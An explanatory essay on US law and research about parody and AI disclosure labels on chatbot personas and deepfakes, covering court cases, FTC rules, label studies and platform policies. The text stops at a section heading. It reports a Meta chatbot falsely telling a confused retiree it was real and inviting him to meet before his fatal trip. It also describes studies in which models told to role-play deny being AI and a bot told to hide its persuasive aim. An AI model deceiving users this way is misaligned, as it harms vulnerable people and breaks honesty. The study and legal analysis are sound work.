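American courts don't require a parody to carry a label, and they don't treat something as a parody just because it has one. A label or disclaimer can only change what people believe about a persona, so its legal effect depends on how much those beliefs matter to the claim being brought.

### Parody without a label

In 2016 Anthony Novak made a Facebook page that copied the name and profile picture of the police department in Parma, Ohio. In less than a day he published half a dozen posts, including one that offered free abortions in a police van. Nearly a dozen people called the station, some to ask whether the page was real, and the calls took 12 minutes in total. The department posted a warning about the fake page. Novak copied the warning onto his own page and deleted comments that said it was fake. Officers arrested him under an Ohio law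 against using a computer to disrupt police operations. He spent four days in jail, and a jury later acquitted him.

Novak then sued the officers and the city. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Cincinnati let some of his claims continue. In *Anthony Novak v. City of Parma*, Judge Amul Thapar asked whether a reasonable reader, rather than the "most gullible person on Facebook", would take the posts as stating actual facts. A few confused callers could not settle whether the page was a parody. He also wrote that "a parody need not spoil its own punchline by declaring itself a parody", relying on *Campbell*, where the Supreme Court had seen no reason to make parodists state the obvious. He left it to a jury to decide whether Novak's page qualified.

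No jury did, because the same court ruled against Novak three years later. In *Novak v. City of Parma*, Thapar (2022) gave the officers immunity because no earlier case had clearly established a right to delete the comments or copy the warning. He called it a difficult question whether those acts were protected speech, since the First Amendment does not protect impersonating the police. A parodist may therefore omit a label but takes a risk by removing labels that other people add. A creator who instructs a bot to say it is the real senator takes a similar risk, particularly if the bot says so when a user asks.

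Novak asked the Supreme Court to hear his case, and the satirical newspaper *The Onion* filed a brief supporting him in October 2022. The brief is partly a parody itself, claiming a daily readership of 4.3 trillion, but it makes a serious argument. It says that a parodist adopts the form of the thing he is mocking so that readers briefly believe the piece, then notice that it is absurd and see how easily the form commands belief. A notice at the top would prevent this by keeping readers from being fooled at all. *The Onion* acknowledged that some people never notice the absurdity, and a Chinese state news outlet once republished its article naming Kim Jong-un the sexiest man alive. But *The Onion* argued that the law should not set its standard by such readers.

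The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2023, so the brief is not law. Its argument is persuasive for written satire, where the absurdity usually appears in the headline. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, because the user might leave before the first obvious joke and other readers cannot comment in a private chat to warn them. Many readers also recognize *The Onion*'s name and know what to expect, an advantage most bots lack.

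### A label on something that is not parody

The words "A Parody" on the cover of *The Cat NOT in the Hat!* did not protect it, because the tests for parody concern a work's content and use. If a label were enough, a company could sell any celebrity's picture without permission by printing "parody" on it.

Thapar wrote in 2022 that a scammer who copies the State Department's website could still face prosecution for impersonating a government agency, even if the site included some jokes. A site with a label but no jokes would have an even weaker defence.

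A label still has some value as evidence that the maker meant to joke, and a judge applying Missouri's predominant use test might give that intention some weight. A label may also prompt the audience to look for mockery they would otherwise miss. Neither effect helps much when there is little or no joke, as with the flirtatious Swift bots.

### Using someone's identity

A notice has almost no effect on a claim for appropriation of identity, because the claimant does not have to prove confusion. The baseball cards in *Cardtoons* carried a notice saying that they were a parody and were not licensed by the league or the players' union. The appeals court found no likelihood of confusion, so the trademark claim failed. The notice did not help against the publicity claim, which Cardtoons defeated only by relying on the First Amendment.

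Under the proposed NO FAKES Act, a disclaimer would likewise be no defence. Under existing law, a disclaimer can make a small difference. A defendant in federal court could cite it to argue, along the lines of the Ice Cube ruling, that the celebrity was not injured. But it could also help the celebrity prove the knowing use that California's section 3344 requires.

### Suggesting an endorsement

A false endorsement claim depends on what people are likely to believe about the celebrity's involvement. Federal courts in California generally weigh eight factors:

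1. How well the product's intended customers know the celebrity.
2. How closely the celebrity's fame relates to the product.
3. How much the imitation resembles the celebrity.
4. Whether anybody was actually confused.
5. Whether the two sides sell through similar channels.
6. How much care customers take before buying.
7. Why the defendant chose this celebrity.
8. Whether either side is likely to expand into the other's market.

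A disclaimer bears on several of the listed factors, though it is not one itself. It may reduce actual confusion, and it may suggest that the defendant did not intend to deceive. It does not change the resemblance or the celebrity's fame, which are usually the strongest factors against an AI persona. Users also take little care over a free bot that they can open with one tap, so they are less likely to read the notice.

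In *Allen v. National Video* (1985), Woody Allen won against a video rental chain that had advertised with a photograph of a lookalike. One version of the advertisement said in tiny print at the bottom that an agency had provided the "celebrity double". The judge thought that most readers would miss the notice, and that even those who read it might think Allen was involved, because it said only that the man in the picture was someone else. An effective disclaimer had to be bolder and state that Allen did not endorse the company.

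Like "celebrity double", the label "This is an AI" leaves open whether the celebrity approved the product. Some celebrities license AI versions of themselves, so a user who knows that a Taylor Swift bot is software may reasonably assume that she approved it. A non-affiliation disclaimer directly corrects that assumption.

Parodists have also lost in court when their disclaimers were hard to see. In 1994 a federal appeals court ruled against a humour magazine that had printed a mock advertisement for "Michelob Oily" beer on its back cover. The disclaimer was so small that the judges considered it virtually undetectable. In a survey, 6 percent of people took the page for a real advertisement, but more than half thought the magazine had needed the brewer's approval. The second figure is weak evidence of confusion, since those people may simply have misunderstood the law. The judges still relied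 on the survey and suggested that the magazine could have altered the brewer's marks more or made the disclaimer prominent.

A defendant whom a court has already found liable for infringement may propose a disclaimer to avoid a complete ban. In a 1987 dispute between the television channels HBO and Showtime, the federal appeals court in New York held that such a defendant must produce evidence that the disclaimer would significantly reduce confusion. A chatbot company would need to test its disclaimer with real users, preferably in long conversations, because a notice on the profile page may have little effect by the fiftieth message.

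### Words that people take as fact

The test in defamation law is whether a reasonable reader would take the words as a statement of fact about the plaintiff. A label helps to decide this, but judges also consider the rest of the context. *Hustler*'s mock advertisement had a line at the bottom telling readers not to take it seriously, and the table of contents listed it as fiction. The jury might well have found its claims about Falwell and his mother unbelievable even without the disclaimer.

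The *Dallas Observer* won a libel case over a satirical story that carried no label. In 1999 a Texas judge jailed a 13-year-old over a violent school essay, and the newspaper responded with an invented story in which the same judge jailed a six-year-old for a book report on *Where the Wild Things Are*. Some readers believed it, and the judge and the district attorney sued. The Texas Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper in 2004, holding that a reasonable reader would have recognised the satire from the story as a whole.

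A general disclaimer is much less useful when a particular sentence sounds true. The Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that a writer cannot escape liability by putting "in my opinion" before an accusation of lying, because the statement still implies that the person lied. A "parody" label at the top of a chat should have no greater effect when an AI persona of a senator falsely claims to have voted to close a hospital. If the persona boasts about taking sandwiches from children, it hardly needs the label, because nobody would believe the claim.

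An AI disclosure may help the company more here than a parody label. In 2025 a Georgia court rejected a libel suit by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as an embezzler. The judge pointed out that OpenAI warned users about errors and that the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. She also had other reasons, including the lack of fault and damages, so the warning alone might not have been enough. A company that gives a persona a real doctor's name weakens its warning, because the name encourages users to trust the answers.

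### Consumer deception and the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, can act against a persona even if the person it imitates does not object. The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. It judges the "net impression" of the whole presentation, so a misleading claim in large print can be deceptive even if the small print is accurate. One company mailed people cheques for about $3.50. Cashing a cheque signed the recipient up for a paid internet service, as small print on the back explained. A federal appeals court held in 2006 that the mailing was still deceptive.

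The FTC's endorsement guides, revised in 2023, call for a notice that consumers will find hard to miss, easy to understand and, online, unavoidable. A spoken claim needs a spoken disclosure, and nothing else in the communication should contradict the notice. The guides concern advertising and do not bind courts, but they show how the agency would probably approach a chatbot. A written label on the profile page would not suit a persona that users talk to by voice. The Meta bots that claimed to be the real star contradicted their own labels.

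The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) proposed to prohibit impersonating individuals. The agency had just finalised a rule against impersonating governments and businesses, which allows it to seek civil penalties in court. It said that complaints about impersonation fraud were surging and that AI deepfakes could worsen the problem. It also asked whether the rule should cover companies that supply the means of impersonation, a change that could reach an AI platform that knew, or had reason to know, what its customers were doing.

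The FTC's proposal to extend its impersonation rule to individuals has not become law, as far as the public record shows. The latest step appears to be a notice of an informal hearing, published in December 2024. For now, the rule covers a persona of a singer only if the persona also poses as a business or falsely claims a connection with one. The FTC can still use its general power over deceptive practices, but that power would not reach an obvious parody, because it would not mislead a reasonable consumer. Taylor Swift could not bring such a case herself, since only the FTC can enforce the federal statute.

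### When the government requires the label

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then the vice-president. In it, an AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He titled it "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). Elon Musk reposted the video on X without the parody notice, the Associated Press reported at the time. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, replied that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal", according to *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (Spoto, 2025). Newsom signed two bills on political deepfakes that September. Kohls sued minutes later, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln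 Law Institute.

One of the bills, AB 2839, prohibited digitally altered media that would look authentic to a reasonable person, showed a candidate doing or saying something they had not, and was reasonably likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. Anyone who received such a video could sue. The law permitted satire and parody only with a notice identifying the video as manipulated for that purpose. The notice had to stay on screen throughout and be at least as large as the largest other text in the video. Kohls's lawyers complained that a notice of that size would not fit on his videos.

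Judge John Mendez blocked the law provisionally in October 2024, and California did not appeal. In August 2025 he made the block permanent in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections, citing robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters to stay at home. But the law restricted speech based on topic and viewpoint, since it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one. California therefore had to use the least restrictive means available.

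Mendez thought California had not tried less restrictive alternatives. The state could have prohibited only false statements about when and where to vote, or allowed only the candidates to sue. It could also have relied on fact-checking, including the notes that X's users add to one another's posts. California's expert replied that deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counteract. That is a fair objection, but Mendez found no substantial evidence that the alternatives would fail.

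California argued that parodists had nothing to fear because they could add the notice. Mendez answered that requiring the notice forced them to speak. He observed that it would often fill the screen, and cited an earlier ruling against a San Francisco health warning that took up only 20 percent of an advertisement. He wrote that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke." His argument went beyond the size of the type. The state asked him to keep the label requirement and drop the size rule, but with the ban gone, the requirement would have applied to jokes and not to fakes meant to deceive.

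He also found the law too vague. At the hearing, California's lawyer would not take a position on whether it covered the Harris video. A comedian could hardly be expected to know before posting if the state could not tell after a year of litigation. The order only stops California from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls and two other plaintiffs, the satirical site The Babylon Bee and the commentator Kelly Chang Rickert. California does not appear to have appealed this ruling either.

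The other bill, AB 2655, failed for a different reason. It required platforms with at least a million Californian users to remove some election deepfakes and label others after users reported them. Mendez held that Section 230 overrides it, because deciding whether to remove a post is a publisher's work and adding a label resembles editing. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) explains that he did not rule on the First Amendment question. California has appealed, arguing that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers because it leaves them no editorial choice. X Corp. replies that Section 230 forbids taking away a publisher's choices. In Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), the other challengers ask the appeals court to reject the law on free-speech grounds as well. The court does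 not appear to have ruled.

A second federal judge, Shanlyn Park, followed Mendez on 30 January 2026 and struck down a Hawaii law that banned recklessly distributing deceptive election media without a disclaimer, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reported. The penalty could be 30 days in jail for a first offence and a year for a second, according to The Federalist's *In a Big Win for Free Speech, Judge Blocks Hawaii Law Censoring* (2026). Park repeated Mendez's sentence about killing the joke. Both are trial judges, so their rulings do not bind other courts.

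Platforms may impose the labels that California could not, because the First Amendment restrains governments and YouTube is a private company whose users accept its terms. Under *Moody*, moderation is also the platform's own expression. *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* (Masnick, 2026) reports that a Florida judge again found in June 2026 that the First Amendment protects such choices. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reported that Kohls's video was still on YouTube in 2026, with a parody label and a notice reading "altered or synthetic content". Such a notice can spoil a joke as thoroughly as one required by statute. The comedian's remedy is to publish elsewhere, which helps little if the audience is on YouTube. The constitutional problem would return if officials had threatened YouTube to make it add the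 notice.

Even after the California and Hawaii rulings, courts allow governments to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising if they are not unduly burdensome. A rule that a commercial chatbot must identify itself as a machine is therefore easier to defend than a rule that a satirist must announce a joke. A rule for a satirical chatbot with paying subscribers would fall between the two. The EU requires deepfakes to be disclosed, and a lighter form of this duty applies even to evident satire. If an American state copied the EU rule for political videos, the law would face a serious challenge.

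The table assumes that users see the notice in time and that the bot does not contradict it.

| Claim | Parody label | AI disclosure | Non-affiliation disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation of identity | Weak evidence that the persona is a parody | Almost no effect | Almost no effect; may prove that the maker knew there was no consent |
| False endorsement | Helps if the joke is apparent | Little effect, because celebrities license AI personas | Helps most |
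| Defamation | Helps with absurd statements, little with plausible ones | Some help as a warning about errors | Little effect |
| Consumer deception | Helps if users understand what is invented | Corrects a belief that the speaker is human | Corrects a belief that the person approved |

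## Whether labels prevent deception and harm

A notice protects users only if they see it in time and the bot doesn't contradict it. Neither condition held for Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey who died in March 2025. In *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, Horwitz (2025) reconstructed the case from interviews with Wongbandue's family and the transcript of his chats with "Big sis Billie", a character that Meta ran on Facebook Messenger.

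Wongbandue had suffered a stroke years earlier and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. Billie was a variant of a 2023 character that had used the face of the television star Kendall Jenner. Meta had since replaced Jenner's face with a stylised picture of another dark-haired woman but kept the opening greeting. Because the bot was no longer quite an AI persona of a real person, and Horwitz mentions no parody label on it, the case is mainly evidence about AI disclosures.

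The chat with Billie opened with the notice "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." Her first few messages pushed the notice off the screen. "AI" appeared in small type under her name, and a blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, appeared next to her picture.

The whole transcript is about a thousand words long. Wongbandue told the bot that he had had a stroke and was confused, and he never asked for romantic role-play. The bot said it had feelings for him and proposed a meeting. When he repeatedly asked whether it was real, it replied "I'm REAL" and gave him a street address and a door code. On 25 March he hurried out after dark with a suitcase to catch a train to New York, fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

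His daughter Julie thinks he would probably have stopped believing in the woman in New York if the bot, Billie, had not claimed to be real. Nobody can know, since his family could not talk him out of the trip either. But he had asked the bot whether it was real, and it falsely said yes. Meta's internal standards did not restrict bots from claiming to be real people, and four months after his death Billie was still inviting a Reuters journalist on dates.

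A label prevents this kind of deception only if the user sees it, understands it, believes it, remembers it as the conversation goes on, and acts on it. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a parody label on a chatbot meets any of these conditions. The closest evidence comes from studies of AI disclosures, warnings on deepfake videos and humour labels on social media posts.

### Seeing the label

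Platforms often fail to label AI-generated content. In autumn 2025, the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 new items and again found inconsistent results. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. But according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Instagram recognised some images from Meta's own AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

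Users can easily miss labels even when they appear. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* describes TikTok disclosures buried in long lists of hashtags. It also reports that Instagram's label was missing from the web version and often took a second click to find in the app. In *Signals of Provenance* (2025), sighted participants liked single-line labels for their simplicity, but blind and low-vision participants often missed them.

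Even attentive readers sometimes miss labels. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) reports an eye-tracking study of 40 people reading AI-assisted news. Six of them (15 percent) said afterwards that they had not noticed or read the disclosure in at least one session. The sample was small and came from a research campus, where people knew a good deal about AI. People who open a free celebrity bot for fun are probably less careful.

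A company can make a notice hard to miss. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, showed people an AI disclosure on a card before a chat and on a banner throughout it, and 97.8 percent recalled it afterwards. Character.AI's own notice, "This is A.I.", is in small type. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure By Design*, suggest that companies may deliberately choose such discreet designs to technically comply with the rules without spoiling the illusion.

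### Understanding and believing it

The wording of a label changes what people take it to mean. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, summarise earlier research in which people understood "AI generated" correctly but took "deepfake" or "manipulated" to mean that somebody intended to mislead them. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025) tested ten label designs that differed in colour, icons, position and detail. All ten led people to think the content was AI-generated or edited, but people's trust in the label varied with the design.

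"Parody" is harder to interpret because it describes the maker's purpose. A user might take it to mean that the bot mocks the singer, that it is merely unofficial, or that she is in on the joke. Research on satire suggests that people can recognise comedy and still disagree about its target. In a 2009 study by Heather LaMarre and two colleagues, 332 people watched Stephen Colbert, a comedian who played a conservative commentator on television. Liberals and conservatives found him about equally funny, but conservatives were more likely to think that he was only pretending to joke and meant what he said.

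Labels on satire have worked better. Facebook experimented in 2014 with putting "[Satire]" before some headlines from *The Onion*. In 2019 R. Kelly Garrett and Shannon Poulsen published two experiments, with 218 and 610 participants, on inaccurate political posts. In the first, a label identifying the publisher as a self-described humour source reduced belief in the posts and willingness to share them, while warnings attributed to fact-checkers or other users showed no benefit. The second experiment replicated these findings.

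This is the best available evidence for a parody label. It may not apply well to chatbots, because a reader sees a post and its label together and finishes in a minute, while a bot keeps producing new text, some of which may not be a joke.

Most people believe a label even when it is wrong. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Of those told that an AI wrote it, 94.6 percent believed the label, as did 89.3 percent of those falsely told that a human expert wrote it. People may be just as ready to believe a "parody" label on a bot that contains no parody.

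### Remembering it, and asking the bot

Evidence about long conversations is scarce. The chats in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment lasted only two to six turns, and the banner stayed on screen throughout. Asking people afterwards whether they saw a notice is also unreliable, since 29.5 percent of participants who had seen no label remembered one. Researchers do not appear to have tested whether users keep a notice in mind after fifty messages or after months with the same companion.

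Some legislators have responded by requiring reminders. New York requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. In a chat as short as Wongbandue's, the user might never see the second reminder.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, doubt that reminders that a chatbot is not human will help people who deliberately seek out a companion bot. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their February 2026 opinion paper. They argue that these users already know they are talking to a machine and become attached anyway. Many confide in a bot because it will not judge or tease them, and confiding strengthens the attachment. Reminding isolated people that their only source of support is not human could make them feel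 lonelier and, in extreme cases, might contribute to suicidal thoughts.

Their argument draws on studies of attachment and distress, not on a trial of the reminders that the laws require. Michigan State University (2026) reports that they want research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them. In the American study in *CompanionSim* (2026), people rated companion chatbots as less likable, and had less "cognitive trust" in them, when the bots described themselves as AI. Lower trust could benefit someone about to take a bot's medical advice, though the bot's maker might see it as a drawback.

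Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's objection does not apply to somebody like Wongbandue, who was unsure whether Billie was human and wanted to find out. A truthful answer would have been more useful to him than a timed reminder. Gausen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether AI models answer such questions truthfully. They asked six text models 20 versions of questions such as "Are you a human?" under different instructions.

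Most of the models admitted to being AI almost every time when told only to be a helpful assistant. When told to play a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most admitted it less than half the time. An instruction never to admit being AI reduced the rate below 1.5 percent in every model. Even when the researchers added a line requiring the model to disclose that it was AI whenever asked, the rate under that instruction stayed below 25 percent.

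The tests used single questions in English, and the models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which newer models have since surpassed. The results are still worrying for AI personas, because an instruction to be Taylor Swift is a role-play instruction much like the one for Jane.

### Acting on it

People who see, understand and believe a label may still respond to the content as if it were unlabeled. Gallegos and colleagues measured people's support for a policy before and after they read a message about it. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that increase by 0.11 points compared with no label, with plausible values from about 2 points lower to 2 points higher. The label also had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they wanted to share it.

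The messages were factual arguments about little-discussed subjects, such as paying student athletes. Readers can judge such arguments without caring who wrote them. An AI persona depends much more on who appears to be speaking, so a label might matter more there. Other research on AI labels has produced mixed results. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that, in a representative British sample, the label made an article seem less accurate but had limited other effects.

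Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran the closest test to a labelled persona, because participants talked to a live chatbot. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies and had been instructed to hide that it was trying to persuade them. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among participants who saw no notice, 13.1 among those who saw the AI disclosure, and 6.3 among those who saw both the disclosure and the bot's actual instructions.

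The AI disclosure probably failed because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. At least 98 percent of every group did, including the one with no label. Disclosing the bot's instructions gave people new information, and learning about its purpose roughly halved its influence. The experiment cannot show whether the stated aim, the method or the instruction to conceal it mattered most, and the effect might fade as people get used to such notices.

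Like the more effective notice, a parody label describes a purpose, which is useful only if the description is accurate. The label prepares users for exaggeration when a bot is instructed to mock a senator, but it misleads them about the bot's purpose when the bot is instructed to flirt.

Warnings on deepfake videos have larger effects, but the videos still influence people who have been warned. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments. In the first two, Americans watched a fictional official apparently admit to taking a bribe. In the third, British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer apparently confess to eating meat. Some viewers first read a specific warning that the video was a deepfake. The table gives the share who judged the person guilty because of what they saw in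 the video.

| Experiment | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, specific warning | Warned and believed it was fake | Confession made inaudible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (175 people) | Not tested | 53% | 54% | 12% |
| Second (275 people) | 86% | 47% | 45% | 10% |
| Third (223 people) | 88% | 56% | 50% | Not tested |

The warning considerably reduced the video's influence, but about half of the people who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it. In the second experiment, that group also included people who had seen only a general warning that deepfakes exist. When people explained why they thought the video was fake, more of them mentioned visual flaws or other features of the video than mentioned the warning, and better fakes will provide fewer of these clues.

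The problem may be smaller than the percentages suggest. Because the official was fictional, participants could reasonably have treated the video as part of the story and answered accordingly. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Some groups were also small. In the second experiment, only 34 people saw the specific warning before the deepfake.

The basic result held up in larger samples. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,250 British adults each, using a video in which a synthetic witness accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run crash. Warned viewers considered the politician less guilty than unwarned viewers did, but guiltier than people who had only read a written account of the crash. The warning accounted for roughly 13 percent of the variation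 in guilt scores in the first experiment and 6 percent in the second. Even a warning combined with an introduction describing the witness as a convicted fraudster removed only about half of the video's effect.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people keep relying on a discredited accusation because they have no other explanation for what happened. Something similar could happen if a satirical bot of a senator makes up a vote to close a hospital. A user who knows the bot is a parody still has no other information about how the senator voted. The warning in the experiments appeared by itself for at least five seconds, and the researchers expect the subtler labels on real platforms to have less effect.

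### What labels do to everything without one

Labeling some content can make unlabeled content look more trustworthy. Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge whether news posts with AI-generated or human-made images were true. People correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9 percent of the time when the image was labeled and 82.1 percent of the time when it was not.

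Despite that small gain, participants who saw labels on some posts became slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones. They were more likely than the control group to believe false claims with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with AI images. They used the label to judge whether a claim was true, although it described only how the image was made.

Psychologists had already found that warnings on disputed news made items without a warning seem more credible, an "implied truth effect". *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect persisted even when researchers explained the labelling policy to participants. Only some of Meta's celebrity bots had labels. A user who had learned to look for the word "parody" might have taken an unlabelled Swift bot for an authorised one, though nobody has tested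 this.

A label's wording may affect how much harm it prevents. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises research comparing labels that say how content was made with labels that warn it could mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but the warnings were better at discouraging people from sharing them. A parody label fits neither category, since a good parody can be made with or without AI and need not mislead anyone.

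### Fake and parody accounts on X

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has more experience with parody labels than any chatbot platform. Its blue check mark used to mean that the company had verified who was behind a prominent account. In November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company, it began selling the mark for $8 a month. An account with a purchased mark imitated the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. The real company apologised to people the message had misled.

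The post was arguably good satire about the price of insulin, but nothing in it showed that it was satire. Musk announced that parody accounts would have to put "parody" in their names, not just in their profile descriptions. In January 2025 X introduced a parody label for profiles and posts. That April it required such accounts to begin their names with a word like "parody" or "fake" and to stop using the same profile picture as the person they imitated.

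Each of these changes moved the notice closer to what people read. People have to click to see a profile description, and an app may cut off the end of a long name. The rule on pictures also changed the imitation itself. X does not appear to have published any data on whether the changes reduced confusion.

Chatbot platforms could easily copy the placement by attaching the label to the bot's name above every message. They would have more trouble reproducing X's audience of other users, who can point out the joke when an account fools somebody.

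### Harms that do not depend on false belief

Even a label that everyone saw and believed would leave some harms in place, mostly to the person imitated.

The people who asked Meta's bots for intimate pictures of celebrities presumably knew that the results were synthetic, so they would have learned nothing from a label. Anne Hathaway's spokesman told Reuters that she was aware of intimate images of her from Meta and other AI platforms. She has the same reason to object to them whether or not they are labelled "parody".

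**Stalking.** Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA worries about obsessive fans. A bot can feed a fan's obsession even if the fan knows it isn't the real star, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's argument suggests that knowing the truth does not prevent attachment. No study appears to show that celebrity bots increase stalking, but the fear is plausible, especially since the Swift bots invited a tester to the singer's Nashville home.

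A singer can lose licensing income even to an accurately labelled imitation, because it can still take customers from an authorised version that the singer might sell. Real mockery does much less of this damage, as the *Cardtoons* court recognised.

The harm of putting words in someone's mouth depends only partly on whether viewers believe the person said them. The viewers whom Clark and Lewandowsky had warned about the bribery video still rated the official as less suitable for public office than viewers who could not hear the confession did. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which support for politicians fell even among viewers who suspected a fake, and fact-checks did not fully restore it.

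In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), homemade deepfakes of invented political scandals created false memories among 443 participants and in some cases reduced their intention to vote for the politician by up to 20 percent. A more reassuring follow-up with 300 people found no lasting effect once the researchers had explained the deception. But a researcher's full explanation gives people much more information than a label does, and few chatbot users ever get such an explanation.

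A recording of a bot's voice or a screenshot of one reply does not include the label on the bot's profile. Musk's repost of the fake Harris advertisement without its parody notice shows how easily a label can be lost. People who encounter the copy may well be deceived, and a better label inside the original chat would not help them. A notice embedded in the audio or image would survive more often, although people can trim a recording or crop a picture.

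### The best case for labels

Labels are still worth having because they cost almost nothing, and a clear one can spare a casual user a few minutes of confusion or an embarrassing message to a friend. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a specific warning reduced the share of people who relied on a fake confession from 86 to 47 percent, which few other cheap measures could match. The humour labels that Garrett and Poulsen tested were effective against the kind of misunderstanding that parody labels are meant to prevent.

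A label also gives a platform an alternative to deletion. If moderators are unsure whether users will recognize that a senator bot is satire, they can label it and leave it running. Keeping satire online can be useful because humorous deepfakes can make people less likely to believe false claims, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Funny deepfake videos can reduce misinformation beliefs*.

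Suppose a labelled Taylor Swift bot has 10 million interactions, about as many as all the Meta employee's bots had together, and users average 20 each. If 2 percent of its 500,000 users miss the label and believe the bot is Swift, it misleads 10,000 people. A more prominent label that halved that rate would protect 5,000 of them.

Apart from the first number, these figures are invented. The true rate could be much lower, because most people recognise a chatbot without being told, or much higher among children and people with dementia. Protecting 5,000 people would justify adding a line of text. But the bot would still have used Swift's identity in all 10 million interactions, and it could still produce sexual images of her, take business from a version she had licensed and feed a stalker's obsession.

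## How persona-generation systems can be constrained

A notice does not change the persona. The company that runs the system can also refuse to create a persona, check its replies before users see them, or remove it after a complaint. All of these controls miss some harmful imitations, and most block some legitimate jokes.

### Current rules on imitating real people

The table compares OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Meta's *Authentic Identity Representation*, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) and ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026). SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, makes the Grok chatbot, and ElevenLabs sells voice cloning. Character.AI's rule comes from *Impersonation Prohibition* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies.

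| Company | Date | Forbidden imitation | Parody |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In force 20 November 2026 | Impersonation; using a likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity" | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic | In force 12 November 2026 | Impersonation that misleads people about who produced something or whether they are talking to a human | Exempt if "clearly disclosed", as are satire and fiction |
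| Meta | Undated rule for accounts | Using a likeness to deceive; speaking as somebody without authority | Not mentioned |
| Character.AI | Same text in May and October 2026 | Imitating anyone, famous or not, without permission | Possibly covered by an exception for "permissible contexts" |
| SpaceXSI | In force 14 August 2026 | Deceptive impersonation; pornographic or defamatory depictions | Not mentioned |
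| ElevenLabs | Updated 9 October 2026 | Impersonation; using a voice without consent | Reviewers consider purpose and context |

OpenAI's rule depends on what an audience might believe, so a photorealistic video of a senator would usually need his permission, but an obvious cartoon would not. Anthropic's rule depends on disclosure. Its June 2024 version instead made an exception for "consent or legal right", which would have required parodists to apply the courts' competing tests. The new wording is easier to apply, but a clear label satisfies it even if the persona contains no joke. Anthropic's separate ban on erotic chats would still exclude the worst of the Swift bots.

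Some of the other wording could prohibit real satire. SpaceXSI forbids portraying a person "in a false light", which satirists often do deliberately, and Anthropic forbids humiliating individuals. Meta's rule for accounts has no parody exception, although a company spokesman told Reuters in 2025 that labelled celebrity characters were acceptable.

Character.AI has the strictest written rule. But bots of K-pop singers have been among the most popular on its platform, and probably few of the singers agreed to them. A rule has little effect unless the company can detect violations and is willing to lose the traffic they bring.

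### Checking consent

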